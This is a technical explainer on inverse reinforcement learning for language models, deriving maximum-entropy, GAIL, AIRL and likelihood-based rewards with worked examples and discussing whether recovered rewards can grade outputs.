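# What rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning reveal, and whether they can judge outputs

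## What it means to recover a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2021, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*). The name also covers the methods for solving that problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early statement of it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to let machines learn skills from examples and to find out which reward a natural system is optimising. Much of the early work dealt with driving and robot control. More recent work applies the same idea to language models, where the behaviour is written text.

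A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to an action, or to a whole course of action, with higher numbers meaning better. A demonstration is an example of behaviour that someone offers for imitation; for a language model, it is usually a prompt together with a response. The expert is whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations, and need not be a person or especially skilled. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), allows the expert to be a large, well-aligned model, and in some of the experiments on language models, one model supplies the demonstrations for another.

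### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, and a reward. Text generation can be described this way too. A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text.

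Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give an example in which the starting state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", so the state becomes "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", and continues until it picks an end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit. The transitions are deterministic because the chosen token is always added to the text, whereas a robot that tells its wheels to turn may slip on a wet floor. All the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model's choice of token.

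The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore just the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This allows two views of the same process. One can follow it token by token, or treat the entire response as one big action taken once, a set-up known as a contextual bandit; *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) uses separate notation for the two. Going from the coarse view to the fine one is easy. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token earns zero except the end-of-sequence token, which collects the reward for the finished response. Going the other way, from a score for the whole response to a sensible score for each token, is much harder, because the final number does not indicate which tokens earned it.

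For most writing tasks, the scheme lacks a reward, because an email to a professor, a summary or a piece of advice doesn't come with a winner as a game of Go does. Sun and van der Schaar describe language generation as a decision process with the reward missing, and the question is where to get one.

### From reward to behaviour, and back

Reinforcement learning means finding a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward on average. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward under which that behaviour would be good or optimal. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so an IRL method always needs a further assumption to choose between them.

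The usual way to learn from demonstrations produces a policy without recovering a reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), called behavioural cloning in robotics, trains a model to raise the probability of the demonstrated responses, token by token. Zeng and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's policy to the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) argue in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that SFT underuses the demonstrations because it yields no explicit objective that a person could inspect, use to choose between finished outputs, or optimise with further training.

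In ordinary language-model training, reward models mostly come from preference pairs. Annotators see two responses to a prompt $x$ and mark the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ to $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices likely.

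The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues illustrates the difference between demonstrations and preference data with a question about how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous reply with an explanation. The preference data pair that reply with a rejected one, roughly "tell the professor you were busy." Since a demonstration comes without a rejected answer, IRL needs another source of answers to compare it with. It commonly samples responses from the model in training and treats the demonstration as better than all of them. Zeng and colleagues call this reasonable if the demonstrations are of high quality, but nobody checks it pair by pair, and a strong model may well sometimes write something better than the demonstration.

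Sun and van der Schaar count learning from preference pairs as IRL, because it also infers an objective from human behaviour. In the older, narrower sense, IRL infers the objective from demonstrations alone.

### A model of an imperfect expert

Real experts are inconsistent. They give different answers to the same question, and some of those answers are worse than others. If a method assumed that the expert always picks the single best response, one clumsy demonstration could rule out every sensible reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raised this problem against earlier methods that looked for a reward making the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Often no such reward exists. Their remedy was to let the expert choose at random, with better options more likely. The form now standard for language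 models is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the expert gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of that response. The reference policy $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives the response probabilities before the reward has any influence. In practice it is a starting model, often one already trained with SFT. The positive number $\beta$ sets how loosely the expert follows the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. No one can compute it exactly for real text because there are too many possible responses.

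If two responses are equally likely under $p_{\text{ref}}$ and their rewards differ by one point, the expert favors the better one by about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the odds are about 148 to 1, and at $\beta = 10$ the choice is close to a coin toss. If the reference policy instead puts 90% probability on a response with reward 0 and 10% on a response with reward 2, the expert at $\beta = 1$ gives the better response only about 45% of the time. How often an expert does something is therefore a poor guide to how much the expert values it, unless we also know how likely it was under the reference policy.

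The formula is not an arbitrary choice. It is the exact solution to a forward problem in which the policy earns reward but pays for straying from the reference:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof that the distribution in the formula, here called $p^*$, maximises the objective. Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $p = p^*$. Engineers commonly use the same penalised objective to train a language model on a reward, so one formula describes both the expert to be explained and the model to be trained. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets $p_{\text{ref}}$ as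 a prior belief about what text to write, the reward as evidence, and $p^*$ as the updated belief.

Older work, including that of Ziebart and colleagues, has no reference policy. It gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so options with equal reward are equally likely. This is the same model with a uniform $p_{\text{ref}}$. For a uniform distribution over $N$ responses, the KL penalty equals $\log N$ minus the entropy of $p$ (a measure of how spread out its choices are). Since $\log N$ is constant, it doesn't affect which policy is best, and penalising distance from the reference is equivalent to rewarding entropy. This version is therefore called entropy-regularised or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control* (2020) states the equivalence in a footnote.

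In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) points out that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. But this changes what the recovered reward means. An analyst who assumes a uniform prior will recover $r(x,y) + \beta \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, while one who uses the reference policy as the prior recovers $r(x,y)$. For text, the extra term is large. It rewards grammar, spelling, ordinary phrasing and everything else that separates English from random tokens. Whatever the expert cared about in particular may add only a small variation to it.

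The simple exponential form also requires deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, it treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them, and Levine shows that an agent following it would take reckless gambles. Generating text involves no random transitions, so the formula applies to whole responses without correction.

Under this model, IRL chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Zeng and colleagues observe that the quantity to maximise is the same as in SFT, with the added condition that the policy be optimal for some reward. This condition restricts the policy only if the reward has a limited form, such as a weighted sum of a few features, because an unrestricted reward can reproduce almost any policy. The model also covers only one kind of imperfection, that of an expert who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It cannot distinguish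 an expert who has a fixed bad habit, or who is confidently wrong about a fact, from one who values the mistake.

### Three uses of a recovered reward

People recover rewards to train a policy that produces better outputs (the generative use), to rank or grade existing outputs (the discriminative use), or to explain what the expert valued. Papers often do not distinguish between these purposes.

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 cab drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted a reward made up of penalties, expressed in seconds, for different kinds of road and turn. The resulting model generated routes fairly well. Given only a start and a destination, its most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

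The fitted weights do not necessarily explain why cab drivers choose their routes. They include a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which helps to discourage routes made of many short roads. But segments are a mapmaker's units, and the penalty may stand in for the bother of crossing junctions or for something else that short roads have in common. It would be rash to conclude that drivers dislike segments themselves.

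Now suppose a dispatcher wants to use the recovered reward to grade two trips to the airport. Both drivers took similar roads and made the same turns, but one drove into a traffic jam that had been reported on the radio. The two trips get the same score because traffic is not among the features. The reward could still distinguish either trip from a random route through the city.

Good grading does not guarantee good generation either. Suppose a set of road costs correctly ranks any two routes that real drivers take, but the map wrongly lists a hospital's service lane as a fast open road. Grading drivers' routes never exposes the mistake because no driver has used the lane. A route planner that searches the whole map will find the lane and send cabs down it.

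Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm generates a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never find the reward that explains the expert's behavior. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, two policies with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore only needs to match the expert's feature averages, which it can do with the wrong weights.

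Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) suggested in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations might yield "discriminative in addition to generative improvements" for language models.

### How to measure a grader

Three measures recur in this work. Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, such as an expert output or a correct answer, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Best-of-N measures how much selecting by reward improves the output, by sampling N outputs for a prompt, keeping the one with the highest score, and checking how good it is.

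They can disagree because the expert model leaves part of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it, so demonstrations cannot determine these constants. The constants do not affect best-of-N, or pairwise accuracy when both responses answer the same prompt. They do affect an AUC pooled over many prompts, because it also compares responses to different prompts.

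The choice of negative examples matters at least as much. Wiliński and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for adult users and one for children, to tell demonstrations by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from responses by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The classifiers used eight features of a response, including topic, length, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out data, the AUC was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. They then used each classifier to pick the best of 16 responses by the smaller model, and had another model judge the pick against a random one of the 16. Excluding ties, the pick won 54% of the time for adults, within sampling error of chance, and 63% for children.

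Telling two models apart is easier than telling apart answers from the same model. The 16 candidates were also rather alike, which Wiliński and colleagues offer as a plausible explanation for the gap. Even a perfect grader would have had little to choose from, so the modest win rates do not establish how good this grader was.

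## Extracting a reward by separating expert outputs from other outputs

A separate scoring function usually learns to distinguish the demonstrations from text generated by the model being trained. Its score measures how much an output resembles the expert's work rather than the model's, which can differ from how good the output is.

### Matching average features

The simplest scoring function uses a feature map $\phi$, a fixed function that turns an output into a list of numbers called features. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $w \cdot \phi$. In their example of driving, one feature might record a collision and another the use of the middle lane. For a chatbot's reply, the features could be its harmlessness rating and its length.

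With a reward of this form, a policy's average reward is $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the policy's list of average features. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin:

$$\max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\; \min_{j}\; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j).$$

Here $\mu_E$ is the expert's average and $\mu_j$ is the average of policy $j$. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, that policy is added to the list, and the search for weights starts again. The process stops when no weights separate the expert from the list by more than a small tolerance. Abbeel and Ng point out that the search for weights is the same problem a support vector machine solves, with the expert's average labelled $+1$ and the policies' averages labelled $-1$. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward function"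 as a classifier that can tell the expert from every strategy found so far.

When there is only one policy on the list, the best $w$ points from the policy's average to the expert's. Suppose the two features are harmlessness, scored from 0 to 1, and length, measured as a fraction of the maximum allowed. The expert averages (0.90, 0.53) and the policy averages (0.60, 0.30). The difference is (0.30, 0.23), and scaling it to unit norm gives weights of about 0.79 on harmlessness and 0.61 on length.

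This reward can rank a new harmful reply above a new harmless one. A long, harmful reply with features (0.4, 1.0) scores 0.93, while a short, harmless one with features (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.84. The expert may have written longer replies only because it takes more words to refuse politely and suggest something else, but the calculation doesn't account for why the replies differ. It rewards any difference between the expert's replies and the others, including differences we don't want to reward.

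Another round can correct the ranking. Suppose reinforcement learning on these weights produces a long-winded policy that averages (0.70, 0.95). The weights that best separate the expert from both policies are then about (0.99, −0.15), which give the short harmless reply 0.86 and the long harmful one 0.24. The harmless reply now ranks higher, and the weight on length has changed from positive to negative, although the demonstrations are the same. That weight describes the expert relative to the policies in the comparison, so its sign does not show whether the expert likes or dislikes long replies.

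### The maximum-entropy gradient

The margin method uses only averages. The model of an imperfect expert due to Ziebart and colleagues gives every output a probability, so one can instead choose the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. In the version with a reference policy, and with $r = w \cdot \phi$, the log-probability of a demonstration is

$$\log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{w \cdot \phi(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_w(x).$$

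The first term does not depend on $w$. The derivative of the second is $\phi/\beta$. The derivative of $\log Z_w$ is the average of $\phi/\beta$ under the fitted model $p_w$, because $Z_w$ is a sum of exponentials and differentiating its logarithm weights each response by its probability. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_w = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{p_w}[\phi]\Big).$$

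Each step raises the weight on whatever the expert has more of than the fitted model, and fitting ends when the averages agree.

At $w = 0$ the fitted model is the reference policy. If that is the policy in the example, the first step points along (0.30, 0.23), the same direction the margin method gave, but the final weights are usually different. Suppose that under the policy the two features are uncorrelated and roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for harmlessness and 0.25 for length. Multiplying a normal distribution by $\exp(w \cdot \phi/\beta)$ shifts each feature's average by its variance times its weight, divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, matching the expert therefore requires weights of $0.30/0.0225 \approx 13.3$ on harmlessness and $0.23/0.0625 \approx 3.7$ on length. The short harmless reply now scores 12.7 and the long harmful one 9.0, which reverses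 the ranking from the first margin result.

The policy's replies already vary a lot in length, so a small reward for length is enough to make them longer on average. Making them less harmful takes a larger reward for harmlessness. But the reward still increases with length, so a harmful reply can offset part of its penalty by being longer.

The second average in this gradient is hard to compute because it covers every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Ziebart and colleagues had the same problem with routes on a road network of more than 300,000 segments, and they solved it without listing the routes. The total weight of all the ways onward from a junction does not depend on how the driver got there, so their algorithm computes it once and reuses it for every route through that junction.

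Text has no junctions of this kind, because the state is the entire text so far. Two different openings never lead to the same state, so there is nothing to reuse.

Sampling is the obvious way to estimate $Z$, but the samples have to come from the model that fits the current weights, and that model changes with every step. Ho and Ermon (2016) complained in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that many IRL methods need an extreme amount of computation because they run reinforcement learning in an inner loop. Another option is importance sampling, which draws from another policy and gives more weight to the samples that the fitted model would have produced more often. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to put such an estimate of $Z$ inside a classifier.

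### Training a discriminator

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell expert outputs from a policy's outputs. The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), where one network produces data and another tries to tell it from real data. Ho and Ermon applied it to imitation and called their method GAIL, after the title of their paper. Write $D(s,a)$ for the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels). The objective is then

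$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much randomness the method encourages. Training alternates between the two players. The discriminator takes a step towards better classification, and the policy takes a step towards actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

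Ho and Ermon derived this objective from IRL. They proved that recovering a reward by maximum-entropy IRL and then training a policy on it amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often each combination of state and action occurs in the expert's behaviour. If the reward can be any function, the match has to be exact. This is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do in them. If the reward must be a weighted sum of features, only the feature averages have to match. The GAIL objective penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only when the two are identical, but a neural network can still estimate it from samples.

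The difference was large in some of Ho and Ermon's nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid body, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance. On a four-legged body called Ant, matching linear features produced policies that consistently did worse than random actions. These results measure how well the policies performed, and Ho and Ermon did not set out to show that the discriminator accurately describes what the expert wants.

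What the discriminator does measure follows from a short derivation. Treat a whole response $y$ to a given prompt as one action, and let $p_E(y)$ and $p_\pi(y)$ be the probabilities that the expert and the policy produce it. The value $D(y)$ affects the objective only through

$$p_E(y)\log D(y) + p_\pi(y)\log(1 - D(y)).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $p_E(y)/D(y) = p_\pi(y)/(1 - D(y))$, and hence

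$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y) + p_\pi(y)}.$$

This is a maximum because the expression is concave in $D(y)$. *Generative Adversarial Networks* contains the result as its first proposition, and *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) goes through the algebra line by line. Dividing $D^*$ by $1 - D^*$ cancels the denominators, so the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1 - D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p_E(y)}{p_\pi(y)}.$$

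A response that the expert writes three times as often as the policy gets $D^* = 0.75$ and log-odds of 1.1. One that the expert writes a tenth as often as the policy gets 0.09 and −2.3. The formula has no term for quality, so quality affects these values only if the expert writes good responses more often than the policy does. Any other habit of the expert's affects them in the same way.

To get from this ratio to a reward, substitute the model of an imperfect expert, $p_E = p_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, and take the policy's samples from the reference policy. The log-odds become

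$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

An ideal discriminator therefore recovers the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, without computing $Z$. In the example with normally distributed features, it would recover the same weights as the maximum-entropy fit, 13.3 and 3.7. If the samples come from another policy $\pi$, the log-odds include an extra term, $\log(p_{\text{ref}}/p_\pi)$, that does not depend on the expert.

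*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses these log-odds as the reward for a whole response. This is convenient because a neural classifier normally computes the log-odds before converting them to a probability. Wiliński and colleagues use $\log D$ instead. Both rewards increase with $D$, so they rank responses identically.

If neither the expert nor the policy ever produces a certain response, both probabilities are zero and $D^*$ is undefined for that response. A real classifier still returns a number, by extrapolating from the responses it was trained on. When the classifier is used to grade new outputs from a different model, many of them could be responses of this kind.

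### AIRL and the reusable reward

A GAIL discriminator scores outputs relative to the current policy, so if the policy catches up with the expert, the score flattens to one half everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore do not count GAIL as a method for recovering rewards. Their own method, AIRL, builds on *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), which contains a proof that one sample-based form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a generative adversarial network whose discriminator receives the generator's own probabilities as an input. AIRL applies this to single actions:

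$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is known, so training adjusts only $f$ in the log-odds, $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. When the policy matches the expert and $D$ equals one half, $f$ must equal $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is then the expert's log-probability. Say the expert picks one token 80% of the time and another 20%. At the end of training, the GAIL log-odds are zero for both, while $f$ is −0.22 for the common token and −1.61 for the rare one.

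So $f$ remains after training, but Fu and colleagues were not satisfied with it because it equals the advantage, which in reinforcement learning is how much an action gains over the typical value of the state. An advantage already contains the expert's solution to the task. It rewards each move for agreeing with what the expert would do in the original environment, so if an open corridor is later blocked, it still rewards steps towards the corridor.

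They traced the problem to reward shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. This pays a bonus for entering a promising state and takes it back on leaving, so the best policy stays the same and demonstrations from one environment cannot reveal whether the bonus is there. AIRL gives the bonus a place of its own:

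$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping, leaving $g$ as a reward that can be used in a new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant, under conditions on the environment and on the true reward. In their control experiments, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL, and it did much better when they changed the environment and trained a new policy on the recovered reward.

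*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) goes back to the plain $f(s,a)$, on the grounds that many problems with fixed datasets offer no access to the actual next state. With text, the next state is always available, since it is just the prefix with one more token. But splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$ still does not by itself single out a reusable reward for a language model. Every prefix has exactly one history, so for any $g$, one can start at the prompt and choose $h$ for each longer prefix in turn so that $f$ equals the expert's log-probability. The discriminator therefore fits perfectly whichever $g$ is chosen.

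### What the scorer can see

Several seemingly technical choices in building one of these scorers determine what its reward means. The most visible is the feature map. A discriminator that works on features estimates the ratio between two distributions of features, so responses with the same features get the same score however much they differ otherwise. A small feature map can exclude the expert's favourite phrases and punctuation, but it also excludes factual accuracy if no feature measures it. Wiliński and colleagues say that their method cannot recover demonstrated behaviour that the features do not expose. Their helpfulness and harmlessness features are ratings by another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, so mistakes in those ratings carry over into the reward.

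Abbeel and Ng show that missing features do limited harm if the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the included features. If the two differ by at most a small amount in every state, the trained policy falls short of the expert by at most a proportionally small amount. Assuming such a small difference may be reasonable for a driving simulator, but it is hard to see how anyone would check it for good writing.

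The form of the score matters as well as the list of features. Wiliński and colleagues show that a linear score can detect only differences in average features, while their quadratic score also detects differences in the averages of their squares and pairwise products. For example, an expert might answer half of all questions in one line and the other half with an essay, while a policy always writes a medium-length reply. If the average lengths are equal, a linear score on length cannot separate the two. A quadratic score can, by rewarding very short and very long replies, but it does not distinguish the questions that need an essay from those that need one line. That would require a feature relating the length of the reply to the prompt.

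A larger scorer, such as a neural network that reads the raw text, can come closer to the full ratio $p_E/p_\pi$ and so capture more of the differences between the sources. But with only a few hundred demonstrations, it can also memorise them, and the reward then shows only whether an output was in the training set. Wiliński and colleagues cite experiments by Damani and colleagues (2026) in which discriminators that read whole stories came to rely on length and destabilised training, while discriminators that used summarised features were more stable.

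*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses the largest critic of these methods, a language model that reasons before deciding which answer came from the expert. Reinforcement learning trains the critic together with the policy. Such a critic could work through a proof and find the faulty step, which a list of eight features could not catch. However, it has no weights on named features for a person to read, and it is still trained to identify the expert's answer, so finding an error helps it only when the error distinguishes the policy's answer from the expert's.

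For models that write out their reasoning, someone must also decide how much of the output to show the scorer. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) points out that TextGAIL, an earlier adversarial method for language, would need the expert's reasoning traces for such models, and these are often unavailable. The newer method learns a continuous reward from reference answers alone. This makes far more data usable, but the scorer has no examples of good or bad reasoning to learn from, so it can't distinguish a lucky guess from a sound derivation that ends in the same words.

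### Tokens or whole outputs

GAIL and AIRL were designed for single actions, which for a language model means tokens. A score for each token tells the policy where in a response it went wrong. But the discriminator compares pairs of prefix and token, and the frequency of a pair is the frequency of the prefix times the probability of the token given the prefix. Writing $\rho(s)$ for the frequency of prefix $s$, the log-odds therefore split into two parts:

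$$\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)} + \log\frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The first part scores everything before the token, and only the second part scores the token itself. If a reply opens with an insult that the expert would almost never write, every later token starts with a heavy penalty, including the tokens of a good apology. Low discriminator scores on those tokens therefore don't show that the expert dislikes apologies.

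Summing token scores also introduces a length bias that does not depend on the demonstrations. GAIL's original reward, with the labels used here, is $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, so every extra token adds to the total and the sum favours long responses. With $\log D$, which is always negative, every extra token subtracts from the total and the sum favours short responses. If each response gets a single score instead, both rewards give the same ranking.

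A single score for the whole response avoids both problems and suits grading, where the outputs are already complete. But it doesn't assign credit to individual tokens, and it is poorly suited to AIRL's special form of $D$. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of −139, so $D$ is practically 0 or 1 unless $f$ is within a few points of that figure. Fu and colleagues found that the whole-trajectory version learned very poorly on control tasks, which they attributed to the high variance of its estimates.

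### What counts as a negative example

Because the log-odds are based on a ratio between two sets of outputs, the reward depends as much on the non-expert outputs as on the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar examined this by pairing GPT-4's demonstrations with responses from two much smaller models, GPT-2 for harmlessness and the two-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. The natural set-up treats GPT-4's demonstrations as positives and the small model's own responses as negatives. They warn that GPT-4's verb choice and formatting can then dominate the reward, because these features make the two models easy to tell apart.

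Sun and van der Schaar expected harder negatives, taken from the small model after SFT on the demonstrations, to make this problem worse. Fine-tuning closes much of the gap in quality, so GPT-4's quirks make up a larger share of the remaining difference between the two models' outputs.

Negatives can also be too easy to tell apart from expert outputs. If the two sources hardly overlap, almost any cue separates them perfectly, and training doesn't push the discriminator to learn a finer one. Wulfmeier and colleagues had a version of this problem when they applied GAIL to Google's T5 models. They had to start from a model already trained with ordinary likelihood training, so that its outputs were similar enough to the dataset.

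*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately includes both expert and policy text among its positives and its negatives. The positives are the expert's reasoning traces and the policy's responses that reach the expert's answer. The negatives are the policy's responses that reach a different answer and expert traces that the method has corrupted. The source of a response is therefore a much weaker clue to its label, which should make the discriminator rely more on errors. This is a sensible design, but it requires final answers that a program can compare, so it would be hard to apply to something like a letter of condolence. It also adds information about correctness that the usual contrast between expert and policy doesn't provide.

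Sun and van der Schaar's own solution, which needs no such check, takes positives from the fine-tuned small model and negatives from the same model before fine-tuning. The classifier isn't trained on the demonstrations, so its positives and negatives share a vocabulary and most writing patterns. Of the three rewards the researchers built from demonstrations, this one had the highest win rates when used to pick the best of several responses by the fine-tuned model.

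The drawback is that the reward now values whatever fine-tuning changed, since its ideal log-odds are $\log(p_{\text{SFT}}/p_{\text{init}})$, the fine-tuned model's log-probability minus the initial model's. It misses anything in GPT-4's answers that the small model failed to learn, and it favours any bad habits the model acquired during fine-tuning. The engineer can also run both models and compute this difference exactly for any response with two forward passes and a subtraction, whereas the classifier only estimates it from samples.

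## Reading a reward off a model's own probabilities

Anyone who can run a language model can compute a reward from its probabilities without training a separate scorer. This implicit reward takes little compute and can score any text the model can read. But its ranking of responses depends almost entirely on how probable they are under the model and on what the analyst compares those probabilities with.

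### The reward a policy is optimal for

Consider an agent that collects reward plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Let $v(s)$ be the most it can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, bonus included, and let $s'$ be the state that follows action $a$. Taking $a$ in $s$ is then worth

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma v(s').$$

The best policy makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, just as the model of an imperfect expert does for whole responses. The normalising sum equals $\exp(v(s)/\lambda)$, so

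$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - v(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma v(s').$$

The identity also works in reverse, for any policy that gives every token nonzero probability and any function $v$ that is zero at the end of the text. If we use the formula to define the reward, then $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, and the best policy for that reward is the one we started with. So every language model, whether or not it writes well, is optimal for some reward, and each choice of $v$ gives a different one.

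A language model computes a raw score for every token, called a logit, before it produces probabilities. If we treat the logits as $Q/\lambda$, we can calculate $v$ from them. But adding the same number to every logit in one state changes $v$ without changing the probabilities, and the next-token prediction loss depends only on the probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore warn that the values in a pretrained model's logits can be arbitrarily inaccurate.

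### Adding up the tokens

To grade a whole response, one adds up the rewards of its tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, each token's reward contains the value of the state before it minus the value of the state after it. The value after one token is the value before the next, so the intermediate values cancel in pairs, and what remains is

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \lambda \log \pi(y \mid x) + v(x) - v(\text{end}).$$

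The value at the end is zero, and $v(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the recovered reward ranks those responses exactly as likelihood does.

Suppose a response has two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.0, and let $\lambda = 1$ and $v(x) = 2$. If the value after the first token is 5, the token rewards are −3.5 and 4.0. If it is −1, they are 2.5 and −2.0. Either way they add up to 0.5, which is the log-likelihood of −1.5 plus $v(x)$. The choice of $v$ changes how the reward is split between tokens but not which response to a prompt scores higher. Ranking responses by this reward therefore gives the same pairwise accuracy and best-of-N choice as ranking them by log-likelihood.

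Likelihood is a flawed grader. It favours short responses, as a sum of $\log D$ scores does, because each added token can only lower the total. Twenty tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 total −10, while 200 more predictable tokens averaging −0.1 total −20. Likelihood also splits between different wordings of the same answer. A model might answer "yes" in one standard phrase 40% of the time and "no" in ten equally common phrases the other 60%. "No" is the more likely answer, but each wording of it has a probability of only 6% and ranks below "yes".

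Discounting can change the ranking. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum discounts later rewards too, the intermediate values still cancel, and the total is $\lambda \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + v(x)$, with $t$ starting at zero. This gives early tokens more weight. Suppose one response has log-probabilities of −3.0 and −0.1, and another has −1.0 and −2.5. The first is more likely overall (−3.1 against −3.5), but at $\gamma = 0.5$ the second has the higher discounted sum (−2.25 against −3.05).

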